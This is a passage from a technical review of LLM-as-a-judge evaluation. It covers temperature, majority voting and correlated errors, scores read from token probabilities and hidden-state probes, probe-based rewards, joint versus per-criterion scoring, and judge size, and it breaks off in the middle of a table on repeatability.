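Other studies also found that temperature had little effect on accuracy. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026), the accuracy of a single call stayed between 71% and 73% at temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared judges' scores with the average scores of twelve graduate students on 150 items. On a scale of 0 to 5, the intraclass correlation with the students' scores was 0.81 at a temperature of 0.1 and 0.78 at 1.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 0.76 and 0.74 for Llama 3.3 70B. On the other two scales, the correlations showed no clear trend. For example, on the scale of 0 to 100, Gemini's correlation went from 0.77 to 0.70 and back up to 0.78 as the temperature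 rose from 0.4 to 1.0, which looks more like noise than an effect of temperature.

In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, the judge's repeated scores spread much more widely at higher temperatures, but it still ranked the responses equally well. The researchers had written responses at three known levels of sycophancy, and the rank correlation between the judge's scores and those levels was about 0.88 at every temperature. Ranking was easier in this test because the levels were far apart and the researchers used the mean of five scores, which removes much of the noise in a single score. At a temperature of 0.5, the middle setting, at least half of the 30 responses received the same score all five times, so the noise was concentrated in the rest.

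Lowering the temperature also doesn't remove systematic contradictions. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured how unstable a judge's preferences are within pairs of answers and how often its preferences across a set of answers fail to form a consistent ranking. For Qwen3-4B on the harder test set, the instability score was 0.379 at temperatures of both 0.1 and 0.9, and the number of ranking violations hardly changed.

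*LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that research everyday questions, tested newer models in 11 judge configurations, running each three times on 402 rubric items that people had also labelled. Setting the temperature to zero raised the share of items with three identical verdicts from 94.5% to 98.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the configurations the paper highlights, Gemini 3.5 Flash without reasoning was the most repeatable, with identical verdicts on 99.0% of items, but it matched the human labels on only 75.62%. The most accurate configuration, Gemini 3.1 Pro with low reasoning effort at temperature zero, matched them on 84.25%, so choosing a judge by repeatability alone would have lowered accuracy by almost nine percentage points.

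### One greedy call or three sampled ones

Haldar and Hockenmaier reached a seemingly different conclusion, that turning off sampling makes judges worse. They tested three judges on SummaC, a collection of about 5,200 news summaries that people had labelled as factually consistent or inconsistent with the source article. They had each judge grade every summary three times at a temperature of 0.6 and took the majority verdict. They also ran each judge without sampling. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on consistent summaries and its accuracy on inconsistent ones.

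| Judge | Alpha across three runs | One sampled run | Majority of three | No sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 59.1 | 61.4 | 58.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 69.8 | 72.3 | 69.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 79.4 | 80.6 | 79.2 |

For all three judges, the run without sampling was slightly less accurate than the average sampled run. This is weak evidence that greedy decoding harms accuracy, because the gaps were 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2 points and the sampled runs had standard deviations of 2.06, 0.50 and 0.32. The majority vote improved accuracy much more clearly, beating the run without sampling by 1.4 to 3.0 points. For DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, it also beat the best of the three individual runs.

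The comparison that favours sampling is therefore between three calls and one. An evaluator who can make only one call loses little accuracy by choosing greedy decoding. The trade-off Haldar and Hockenmaier describe between repeatability and accuracy appears when the evaluator can make several calls, because greedy calls rarely differ and so voting over them adds almost nothing.

The researchers also tried to make the judges more consistent by changing the prompt. Adding ten worked examples, an instruction to think step by step, or both left Qwen3's alpha at 0.78, compared with 0.79 before. All three judges were less repeatable on MT-Bench than on the summaries, and Qwen3 gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of the conversations.

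### What a vote can repair

Whether a vote helps depends on how a judge's errors are spread across items. On each item, a sampled judge has some probability $q$ of giving the right verdict. For a two-way choice, a majority vote over enough calls nearly always gives the more likely verdict, which is the right one only if $q$ is above one half. The accuracy of a very large vote is therefore the share of items with $q$ above one half, while the accuracy of a single call is the average of $q$ over all items.

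Three invented judges, each grading 100 items, show what follows from this.

| | Always right | Sometimes right | Always wrong | Expected right, one call | Expected right, very many votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 60 items | 20 items, 70% of the time | 20 items | 74 | 80 |
| Judge B | 74 items | none | 26 items | 74 | 74 |
| Judge C | 60 items | 20 items, 30% of the time | 20 items | 66 | 60 |

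Judges A and B are equally accurate on a single call, but voting improves only Judge A, because Judge B makes the same mistakes every time. Voting makes Judge C less accurate, because on doubtful items it selects the verdict the judge gives more often, which is the wrong one. Similarly, in the essay example, voting moves the score towards 4 whether or not 4 is correct.

A majority vote needs more calls to return the more common score reliably when the judge's scores are more evenly split. With a 60 to 40 split, as for the essay, a vote over three calls returns the more common score 65% of the time, a vote over 11 calls about 75% and a vote over 51 calls about 93%. With a 90 to 10 split, three calls are enough to reach 97%.

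*The Coin Flip Judge?* had both GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare two good answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question at a temperature of 1. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a question differed from the majority verdict. The study then drew smaller random sets of these verdicts and checked how often a set's majority matched the majority of all 50.

| Questions | Match with one call | Calls needed for a 90% match | Calls needed for a 95% match |
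|---|---|---|---|
| All 29 | 86.6% | 3 | 11 |
| 14 with under 10% of verdicts in the minority | about 97% | 1 | 3 |
| 15 with 10% or more in the minority | about 76% | 15 | more than 50 |

Three calls per question are more than necessary for about half of these questions and far too few for the rest. The study sensibly recommends running a few calls on every question, then many more on those where the verdicts split. These figures are for hard comparisons, in which both answers were good. Pairs with a clear winner should need fewer calls.

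This test compares the vote with the majority verdict from 50 calls to the same judge. Nobody checked that majority against human preferences, so a 95% match means only that the vote recovers the judge's usual verdict. A judge that picked the wrong answer in all 50 calls would score 100% with a single vote.

The study also shuffled the order of the two answers between calls, so the flips partly reflect position bias. A judge that always picks the first answer, for example, would appear to flip about half the time. GPT-4.1-mini reached a flip rate of 50% on one question at temperature zero. The study attributes the flips that remain at that setting to the provider's systems, but position bias alone could produce the 50% rate. The curve may therefore overstate how many calls a judge would need with a fixed order.

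Shuffling is still better than a fixed order, which would let position bias push every vote in the same direction. An evaluator can separate the two sources of flips by running the same number of calls in each order and reporting each order's results separately. A judge that always picks the first answer would then produce an exact tie overall.

For numerical scores, averaging repeated calls serves the same purpose as a majority vote. In the same study, repeated scores for one answer had a standard deviation of about 0.60 on a 10-point scale, while the average gap between the two answers to a question was 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. The standard error of the difference between two averages of $n$ calls each is $0.60\sqrt{2/n}$, so an evaluator would need about 31 calls per answer to distinguish a gap of 0.3 points from zero at the usual 95% level. If one of these judges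 gives one answer a 9 and the other an 8 in single calls, that is weak evidence that the first answer is better. Even a well-measured gap shows only that the judge scores that answer higher on average.

### Why repeated votes often add little

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* tested majority voting on LLMBar, a set of 419 answer pairs built to mislead judges. Each vote was a separate sample from the same judge at a temperature of 0.7, so the votes could differ. Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy was 0.463 with 1 vote, 0.475 with 3 and 0.482 with 5.

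The researchers explain such small changes by the correlation between errors. Their model gives each item its own probability $q$ of a correct vote and assumes that $q$ follows a beta distribution across items. If $p$ is the accuracy of a single call and $\rho$ the correlation between the errors of two calls on the same item, the probability that a majority of $K$ votes is correct is

$$\sum_{k>K/2}\binom{K}{k}\frac{B(k+\alpha,\;K-k+\beta)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}, \qquad \alpha = ps,\quad \beta=(1-p)s,\quad s=\frac{1}{\rho}-1,$$

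where $B$ is the beta function. When $\rho$ is close to 0, $q$ is nearly the same for every item and the votes behave like independent draws. When $\rho$ is close to 1, almost every item has a $q$ close to 0 or 1, as for Judge B, and extra votes repeat the first one.

For a judge that is right 80% of the time, the formula gives the following accuracy for a majority of three:

| Correlation between errors | Accuracy with three votes |
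|---|---|
| 0 | 89.6% |
| 0.2 | 85.1% |
| 0.5 | 81.6% |
| 0.7 | 80.5% |
| 0.95 | 80.0% |

Most of the benefit of voting disappears well before the votes become identical. On LLMBar, the measured correlations between votes were 0.944 to 0.972 for the Qwen3 judges and 0.664 to 0.706 for the MiniMax judges. Predictions that assumed independent votes missed the measured accuracy by a median of 0.078 on LLMBar and 0.093 on a second dataset, PandaLM. Using the measured correlation in the formula reduced the median errors to 0.008 and 0.004.

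Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy is below one half, so voting could lower it. If its calls were independent, three votes would lower the accuracy from 0.463 to about 0.445, and five would lower it to about 0.431. With a correlation of 0.95, the formula predicts almost no change. The number of correct pairs instead rose slightly, from 194 to 202. The 95% interval for the single-call accuracy runs from 0.416 to 0.511, so this small rise is no evidence that voting helped. The single-call accuracy also matches the judge's accuracy in the study's main run at a temperature of 0.1, and the change to 0.7 may account for part of the difference.

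These results are compatible with the gains that Haldar and Hockenmaier measured. If Qwen3-32B's three calls on the summaries had been independent, a majority vote would have raised its accuracy from 79.4% to about 89%, but the actual vote reached 80.6%. If we treat balanced accuracy as ordinary accuracy, the formula gives 80.6% for a correlation of about 0.6. The same calculation gives correlations of about 0.4 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.2 for Llama 3.1. The most repeatable of the three judges gained the least from voting, both in percentage points and as a share of what independent calls would have added.

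Voting helped in one experiment because the judges' errors varied from call to call and the judges were right more often than wrong. It did little in the other because the errors hardly varied and the judge was wrong slightly more often than right. Temperature does not explain the difference in how correlated the errors were, since the jury experiment used the higher setting. The judges, prompts and tasks all differed, and neither experiment shows which of these differences mattered.

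The share of items on which three yes-or-no verdicts split limits how much a majority vote can improve accuracy. When two of the three verdicts are right, the majority is right, and the vote gains one third over the average accuracy of the individual calls. When only one is right, the vote loses one third. Voting can therefore add at most one third of a point for each percentage point of split items. In the *LifeSearch* test, Gemini 3.1 Pro at temperature zero gave identical verdicts on 98.0% of items, so voting could have added at most 0.67 points. It added 0.08. No configuration gained more than 0.42 points, and the developers decided to use a single call.

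A higher temperature can help when an evaluator combines several calls. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, a judge had to find the best of four responses. Combining eight calls raised its accuracy from 72.5% to 77.1% at temperature 0 and from 71.7% to 81.5% at temperature 1. The higher temperature barely reduced the accuracy of a single call, and the extra variation between calls made combining them more useful. The gain at temperature 0 is surprisingly large, since those calls should be nearly identical. The paper attributes it to hardware rounding and the lack of a fixed seed.

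Eight calls cost up to eight times as much as one. If the judge's token probabilities are available, an evaluator can sometimes use a single call to estimate how often the judge would give each verdict.

### Votes from different models

Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 shows that if voters are independent and each is right more often than not, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. Language models fall well short of that independence. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, even panels of different models did worse than independent votes would have done, although models from different companies have different training.

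Researchers often express the loss as an effective number of votes. For $n$ judges whose errors have an average correlation $\bar\rho$, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}.$$

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applied a measure of this kind to nine judges from seven model families on three sets of language-inference questions. The panel was worth between 2.0 and 2.5 independent votes. According to the study, weighting the judges differently cannot recover the missing information. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open-weight judges were worth 3.51 independent votes, even when all ten agreed.

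By the same formula, five calls to one judge are equivalent to 1.04 independent votes if their correlation is 0.95, and to 1.3 if it is 0.7. The panels therefore added more information than repeated calls to the Qwen3 or MiniMax judges on LLMBar, but much less than the same number of independent judges would have.

An evaluator who ignores the correlation also overstates how certain a result is. In one example from *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, ten judges voted on 100 pairs of responses. A test that treated the 1,000 votes as independent gave a z-score of 2.03, just above the usual 1.96 threshold for statistical significance. The z-score fell to 1.52, which is not significant, when each pair was treated as one observation.

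## Ways to take a score from a judge

A readout is a way of taking a score from a judge. One readout is to sample the judge many times, but this is a slow way to estimate probabilities that the model has already computed. An evaluator who can see these probabilities can calculate a score from them directly. An evaluator who runs the model can also use its hidden states, the long lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. A probe, a small classifier trained on hidden states, can predict the verdict before the judge writes anything.

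| Readout | Where the score comes from | Access needed | Training examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written verdict | The label or number in the judge's text | Any API | No |
| Token probabilities | The probabilities of the possible answers | The model's weights, or an API that returns token probabilities | No |
| Hidden states | The output of a probe | The model's weights | Yes |

### Scores from token probabilities

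For a criterion with a yes-or-no answer, the usual quantity is the log-probability margin,

$$\Delta = \log P(\text{Yes}) - \log P(\text{No}),$$

which the logistic function $\sigma(\Delta) = 1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$ turns into a number between 0 and 1. In the example about the sky, the judge's logits for the doubtful criterion were 2.0 for "met" and 1.0 for "not met". The margin is 1.0 and the result is 0.73. An evaluator who needs a verdict checks whether the margin is above zero, which gives "met", as greedy decoding does. An evaluator who needs a score can award 0.73 of the criterion's three points, so the answer earns (5 + 2.19) / 10 = 0.72. Averaging many sampled calls at a temperature of 1 would lead to the same number.

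The probability-based score is also less sensitive to rounding. In the earlier near-tie example, rounding flipped the greedy verdict and lowered the answer's score by 0.30, but it would change the probability-based score by only 0.0003.

For scores on a scale, the equivalent is the probability-weighted mean,

$$S = \frac{\sum_s s\,p(s)}{\sum_s p(s)},$$

where $s$ runs over the permitted scores and the denominator corrects for any probability on other tokens. Suppose a judge grades two answers from 1 to 5 and writes only the number.

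| | P(3) | P(4) | P(5) | Greedy score | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 4 | 4.2 |
| Answer B | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 4 | 3.7 |

Greedy decoding gives both answers a 4, and so would a majority vote over many calls. The weighted mean scores Answer A half a point higher and needs only one call per answer, with no sampling.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that the mean of the judge's score distribution consistently beat the most probable score, whether the judge scored answers singly, in pairs or in lists. In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) also found that scores based on the whole distribution usually did better, although the best scoring range varied between judges and datasets.

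The mean is not always more accurate than the most probable label. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested two models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, that return probabilities over a fixed set of answers and write no text. On seven datasets with human ratings, rounding Jev's mean to the nearest level was significantly more accurate than taking its most probable label on four datasets and worse on none. For the Decider, the mean was more accurate on two datasets and less accurate on two. The two methods used slightly different questions, which may explain some of these differences.

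The weighted mean loses much of its benefit when the judge writes an explanation before the score. In the essay example, the greedy explanation opens with praise, so all the probability at the score token is on 5 and the weighted mean is 5, while the average over sampled explanations is 4.4. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* found the same effect in real judges. After step-by-step reasoning, the distribution narrows and the mean comes close to the most probable score. Leaving out the reasoning often improved the results. If a judge's thinking cannot be switched off, the token probabilities describe the verdict after only one line of thought, and the evaluator still has to sample to see the others.

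### Ties and bunched scores

Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, measured how much a judge's whole-number score varies when it scores the same response repeatedly. They had 12 judges score responses to 5,000 prompts, ten times per response, at a temperature of 0.7. The most consistent judges, Qwen2.5 70B and Selene 70B, gave their most common score for a response in 70% to 80% of runs. The least consistent, including Llama 8B, did so in 40% to 50%.

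The scores also bunched near the top of the 1-to-10 scale. Each prompt came with one response that GPT-4 preferred and one that it rejected. The preferred responses usually scored above 8, but Qwen2.5 70B and Selene gave even the rejected ones an average between 7 and 8. This produced many ties, as the figures for two of the judges show.

| Judge | Scale | Preferred response scored higher | Tie | Preferred response scored lower |
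|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1 to 5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1 to 10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1 to 5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1 to 10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

A finer scale broke many ties for both judges. Llama's broken ties mostly became correct orderings, but InternLM's became correct and incorrect orderings in almost equal numbers, as they would by chance. Fewer ties are therefore not evidence of better judging unless someone checks whether the new orderings are correct.

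The probability-weighted mean passed that check for three of the five judges whose results Girrbach and colleagues highlight. Compared with written scores, with ties broken at random, it raised average accuracy across ten sets of response pairs from 74% to 80% for Phi-4, from 76% to 80% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 78% to 82% for Selene. It lowered accuracy from 74% to 64% for Qwen3 14B, which the researchers attribute to poorly calibrated probabilities. The scale may also have contributed, because Qwen models write 10 as the two tokens "1" and "0", and a probability taken from the first token alone would not distinguish a very low score from the highest one. The fifth judge, Prometheus, did not follow the prompt and produced no usable scores.

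Probes worked for both of these judges, with an accuracy of 78% for Qwen3 14B and 73% for Prometheus, whose written scores were 66% accurate. The training examples can be made without GPT-4's labels. Probes trained on pairs of one response from a strong model and one from a weak model did about as well as probes trained on GPT-4's preferences.

These gains are in ranking responses. When the researchers compared scores with ratings from people or GPT-4, the weighted mean did about as well as the written score. The average correlations were 0.59 for both readouts with Phi-4, 0.60 against 0.61 with Llama, and 0.64 against 0.63 with Selene. There is therefore more reason to use token probabilities for picking the best of several similar answers than for producing a grade that matches a human's.

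### What a probe finds in a small judge

*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared all three readouts on Qwen3 models of four sizes. A judge received a question, a response and one criterion, and had to decide whether the response met the criterion. For the written verdict, it returned only a 0 or 1, without an explanation. For the probe, the researchers ran the model on a similar prompt and trained a linear classifier on the hidden state at the last token, leaving the model unchanged.

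They built two datasets. PointRubric has 1,042 general questions, each with six criteria and four responses. They kept a question only if one response earned full marks and another earned at most 3 out of 10, so many of the differences between responses are large. RaR-Science-Static has 1,500 science questions, each with 6 to 11 criteria, a reference answer and an answer from Qwen3-4B. GPT-4o supplied the correct verdicts for both datasets.

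The table gives accuracy on PointRubric, with each criterion weighted by its importance, and macro-F1 on the science set. F1 for "met" combines the share of the judge's "met" verdicts that are correct with the share of criteria actually met that the judge marks as "met". Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", so a judge that always gives the same verdict scores poorly.

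| Judge | PointRubric: written | PointRubric: token probability | PointRubric: hidden state | Science: written | Science: token probability | Science: hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.370 | 0.582 | 0.802 | 0.413 | 0.433 | 0.793 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.518 | 0.766 | 0.875 | 0.443 | 0.449 | 0.835 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.790 | 0.893 | 0.913 | 0.496 | 0.738 | 0.851 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.888 | 0.907 | 0.914 | 0.609 | 0.756 | 0.864 |

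On the science set, a probe on the smallest model beat the written verdicts of a model more than ten times its size. At 1.7B, the written verdict scored 0.443, the token probabilities 0.449 and the probe 0.835. On PointRubric, the three methods scored nearly the same at 8B.

When the 1.7B model's written verdicts were wrong, they were usually too generous. On the science set, the model wrongly accepted 33.7% of the criteria and wrongly rejected 4.2%, while the probe wrongly accepted 6.7% and wrongly rejected 9.0%. One question asked for the main process that releases energy in stars, and the answer was only that hydrogen turns into helium by nuclear fusion. A criterion required the answer to explain that fusion converts mass into energy. The model's written verdict was "met", apparently because the answer was on topic, while the probe's verdict was "not met".

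To explain results like these, *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) argues that judging a text takes much less capacity than writing one, so a small model's hidden states can contain an assessment that its written output doesn't reflect.

The comparison favours the probe, however, because it was trained on GPT-4o's verdicts on the training questions and the unmodified model was not. The researchers also tuned the probe's threshold for "met" on labelled questions but fixed the token-probability threshold at zero, which penalises a judge that leans towards "yes". When they fine-tuned the 1.7B model on GPT-4o's labels, its written verdicts reached 0.902 on PointRubric, above the probe's 0.875, and 0.708 on the science set, closing about two thirds of the gap to the probe. Training therefore accounts for the probe's whole lead on PointRubric and much of it on the science set.

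A probe needs few labels but can lose accuracy on unfamiliar material. With 100 training questions instead of 1,000, the score on the science set fell only from 0.834 to 0.805. When Xie and colleagues added responses from two other model families to the test questions, the score fell to 0.741. Half of the enlarged test was the original responses, so the probe probably did even worse on the new ones. The written verdicts scored 0.394 on the same test.

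All these figures measure how well a small judge imitates GPT-4o. If GPT-4o is too lenient about some kind of error, a probe that learns the same leniency gets credit for it. To check the labels, the researchers had annotators from their own team assess 600 criteria on 100 PointRubric responses without seeing GPT-4o's verdicts. The annotators agreed with GPT-4o on 90.9% of the criteria, weighted by importance, and on which response was better in 96.0% of 50 pairs. Most disagreements were about softer criteria such as completeness and clarity. These results are reassuring, but they are not corrected for chance agreement, they exclude pairs that GPT-4o scored equally, and they do not cover the science set, where the probe's lead was largest. In a separate check on 100 samples, GPT-5's verdicts had a macro-F1 of 0.853 against GPT-4o's. The 1.7B probe's score of 0.835 is close to that, so imitating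 GPT-4o better may bring little further gain.

### The probe as a reward

Xie and colleagues then used the judges to train Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each question and makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely. Only the judge that supplied the rewards changed between runs. GPT-4o scored each trained model on 100 reserved science questions.

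| Source of the reward | Final score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.232 | 0.170 to 0.301 |
| 0.6B probe | 0.562 | 0.490 to 0.631 |
| 1.7B probe | 0.643 | 0.573 to 0.708 |
| 4B probe | 0.588 | 0.514 to 0.659 |
| 8B probe | 0.506 | 0.432 to 0.575 |
| 8B written verdict | 0.594 | 0.523 to 0.662 |

The 1.7B probe produced the best model, which scored 0.643, against 0.594 for the model trained on the 8B judge's written verdicts. The intervals overlap widely and reflect only the choice of test questions, not the variation between training runs, so the safer conclusion is that the small probe did about as well. The 8B judge used 24.98 hours of judging time, 10.7 times the probe's 2.33 hours. Elapsed time fell by much less, from 11 hours 12 minutes to 8 hours 52 minutes, because judge calls ran in parallel and training involves other work.

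The 8B probe agreed best with GPT-4o on the fixed responses, but the model trained on its rewards was the weakest of the five. In a small sample of rewards from late in training, the probe scored every answer above 0.95. GRPO compares answers to the same question, so nearly identical rewards provide almost no training signal, even if the readout can in principle give finer scores.

People also compared the model trained with the 1.7B probe to the untrained model in a blind test of 100 questions. They preferred the trained model on 72 and the untrained one on 6, with 13 ties and 9 unsure. Nobody ran the same comparison against the model trained on the 8B judge's verdicts, so the difference between 0.643 and 0.594 rests on GPT-4o alone.

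### One criterion at a time, or all together

In this study, the small judges assessed one criterion per call, while GPT-4o labelled all of a response's criteria in a single call. Developers use both procedures, which can give different verdicts.

*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared the two modes on HealthBench. Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict in both modes on 88.7% of the criteria, but all the verdicts on a response matched for only 36% of the responses. That is close to what the first figure predicts, since nine independent criteria that each have an 88.7% chance of matching would all match about 34% of the time. Repeated runs with different seeds agreed on at least 98% of verdicts, so randomness in decoding was not the cause. Shuffling the criteria or adding irrelevant ones from other conversations also changed verdicts.

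In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) simplified OpenAI's published rules for its models into a list of 57. They had six judges check 500 conversations against the rules, first one rule per call and then all 57 together, and ran everything five times at a temperature of 1. Depending on the judge, 65% to 79% of the rules showed a statistically significant change between the two methods, and the judge nearly always found fewer violations when it checked all the rules together.

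Liao and colleagues describe a conversation in which a parent asked whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old. The AI model called it generally safe and suggested trying it for a few weeks. The judge, Claude Haiku 5.5, found that this reply broke the rule against giving regulated advice when the prompt contained only that rule, but found no violations when the prompt contained all 57 rules.

The researchers call a judge inconsistent when its verdict on the whole list differs from the strictest of its separate verdicts. Judges were inconsistent on roughly 10–30% of conversations with two rules and 40–80% with all 57. Some of this rise would occur even if the other rules in the list didn't influence how a judge applied each one. If a judge wrongly reports a violation in 2% of separate calls, a harmless response has a 4% chance of at least one false alarm under two rules and a 68% chance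 under 57.

The rule-by-rule comparison avoids this problem, so it is better evidence of leniency. *Mitigating Rubric Interference* also provides evidence that longer lists affect individual verdicts more. On a scale of 0 to 4, the average gap between Qwen3-32B's separate and joint scores for the same criterion grew from 0.20 with two criteria to 0.36 with eight.

When Liao and colleagues told judges to give a verdict on every rule before an overall verdict, three became more consistent and two became less consistent. Training worked better, cutting one judge's inconsistency from 0.709 to 0.375 on new conversations. Rewriting the list of rules also helped. With the two best revisions, which added explicit priorities and exceptions, about a fifth of the conversations went from inconsistent to consistent, while 4% did the reverse.

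Liao and colleagues had no correct verdicts to compare with, so their study cannot show which mode is more accurate. A judge given only "Be concise and conversational" may be too strict, and one given 57 rules may miss a real violation. Rao and Callison-Burch had human labels for about 5,000 response-criterion pairs from nine datasets, and ran three inexpensive recent judges in both modes.

| Judge | Accuracy, all together minus one at a time | Verdicts that differ between modes | Verdicts that differ when the joint call is repeated |
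|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +1.5 points | 24.3% | 13.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +1.4 points | 11.6% | 7.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +0.3 points | 22.6% | 12.1% |

The small advantage of joint scoring for Luna and Gemini came from one dataset of learner essays. Without that dataset, none of the three judges was significantly more accurate in either mode. The two modes still gave the same response different scores more often than repeated calls did, although the eight days between the two sets of runs may explain some of that.

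Scoring one criterion at a time cost about 1.8 times as much as joint scoring with Luna and Gemini, a modest increase given the extra calls. It lets an evaluator add, remove or reorder criteria without affecting the verdicts on the others. In joint scoring, any of these changes can alter the verdict on a criterion whose wording is the same, even with greedy decoding.

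## How judge size changes agreement, repeatability and bias

Small judges cost less per call, and evaluators can run many of them on their own hardware. A larger judge from the same family usually agrees with people more often, but its scores aren't always more repeatable, and it can still favour an answer because of the answer's position or length.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* comes closest to a controlled comparison of judge sizes. It tested four Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4, 14 and 32 billion parameters, as judges of the same material at a temperature of 0.1. The models belong to one series, so they differ mainly in size, although their training may not have been identical.

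### Agreement with people

The table gives the accuracy of the smallest and largest Qwen3 judges on four sets of human labels, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Test | Items | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar (pairs built to mislead judges) | 419 | 0.463 (0.416 to 0.511) | 0.678 (0.632 to 0.721) |
| Chatbot Arena (votes by users) | 1,997 | 0.625 (0.604 to 0.646) | 0.688 (0.667 to 0.708) |
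| PandaLM (pairs from many domains) | 894 | 0.779 (0.751 to 0.805) | 0.769 (0.740 to 0.795) |
| Judge's Verdict (single answers on a three-level scale) | 200 | 0.595 (0.526 to 0.661) | 0.530 (0.461 to 0.598) |

The 32B judge was clearly better on LLMBar and Arena. It scored slightly lower on the other two tests, but the intervals overlap so much that the drop could easily be due to chance.

The researchers also compared each model with the next size up using McNemar's test, which considers only the items that one judge got right and the other got wrong. Suppose the larger judge alone is right on 50 pairs and the smaller judge alone is right on 30. If the two were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would occur about 3% of the time, which normally counts as significant. But the researchers ran 18 such tests, including nine on a series of models from the company MiniMax, and a few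 could pass by luck. They therefore applied Holm's correction, which requires the smallest of the 18 p-values to be below 0.05/18, or about 0.003. Only the steps from 1.7B to 4B on LLMBar and Arena met the corrected standard.

Judges may still improve beyond 4B, but most of the gain in LLMBar accuracy came before that size. Accuracy rose by 0.154 in the first step, which roughly doubled the model's size, and by only 0.061 over the next eightfold increase, from 0.617 at 4B to 0.678 at 32B. The later gain amounts to about 26 pairs spread over two steps, and the study did not test the 4B and 32B judges directly against each other.

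Two tests showed no gain, probably for different reasons. On PandaLM, the best judge in the study had a kappa of 0.753 with the human labels, compared with 0.920 for one human annotator against the others. A better judge could have scored higher, but larger Qwen3 models did not. On Judge's Verdict, the best judge's kappa of 0.620 was already above the 0.562 that the human annotators reached with each other, so the labels may be too noisy to show a real improvement.

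Model family made a bigger difference than size did within the Qwen3 series. GLM-5.1 scored 0.900 on LLMBar, far above Qwen3-32B. It also led on Judge's Verdict, but MiniMax-M2.7 was best on PandaLM and mimo-v2-pro on Arena. An evaluator who picked a judge by its score on one of these tests could easily have picked the wrong one for another.

The benefit of size also depends on the judging task. When Xie and colleagues had Qwen3 judges check one rubric criterion at a time, written verdicts kept getting more accurate as model size increased up to 8B. Most of the difference between sizes disappeared when they used probes to read verdicts from the models' hidden states instead.

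### Agreement beyond chance

Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges from nine providers in March and April 2026, all at temperature zero. The judges ranged from 8 billion to more than 100 billion parameters. The tests used 2,391 comparisons with human preferences from MT-Bench, 350 items with objectively correct answers from JudgeBench, and 2,981 pairs of one preferred and one rejected response from RewardBench.

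| Benchmark | Raw agreement | Kappa | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 78.8% to 85.1% | 0.376 to 0.511 | 38.6 points |
| JudgeBench | 64.5% to 96.4% | 0.271 to 0.875 | 23.7 points |
| RewardBench | 82.9% to 95.6% | 0.616 to 0.898 | 10.2 points |

On MT-Bench, the raw percentages make every judge look good and nearly equal. Their kappas are much lower, but the correction for chance cannot explain the whole gap. If a judge and a human each used three labels equally often and agreed on 85% of items, kappa would be 0.78, whereas the judges with about 85% agreement had kappas of 0.46 to 0.51. The rest of the gap probably arises because the two measures cover different items. When Norman and colleagues calculated raw agreement, they left out comparisons that people had called a tie, but kappa apparently includes them. A judge that rarely declares a tie disagrees with people on nearly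 all of those comparisons, which lowers its kappa. The gap is therefore a poor estimate of how much chance inflates raw agreement.

The choice of benchmark also changed which judge looked best. These judges moved the most between MT-Bench and JudgeBench when ranked by kappa:

| Judge | Rank on MT-Bench | Rank on JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5 | 20 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3 | 13 |
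| GPT-4o | 8 | 18 |

Only Gemini 3.1 Pro was in the top three on all three benchmarks. The MT-Bench ranks deserve little weight, because the judges in 5th and 17th place differ by only 0.035 in kappa. Llama's result on JudgeBench is harder to dismiss, because its kappa was 0.283, against 0.875 for the best judge, Claude Opus 4.6. The two benchmarks also measure different things. A judge can predict well which answer people will like and still miss that a well-written solution to a mathematics problem is wrong.

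### Repeatability

A small judge can be as repeatable as a very large one but far less accurate. Norman and colleagues ran most of their judges three to five times on the same items and calculated Krippendorff's alpha across the runs. They also measured the flip rate after swapping the two answers. The table shows eight of the judges on JudgeBench.

| Judge | Kappa with correct answers | Alpha across repeated runs | Flips after a swap |
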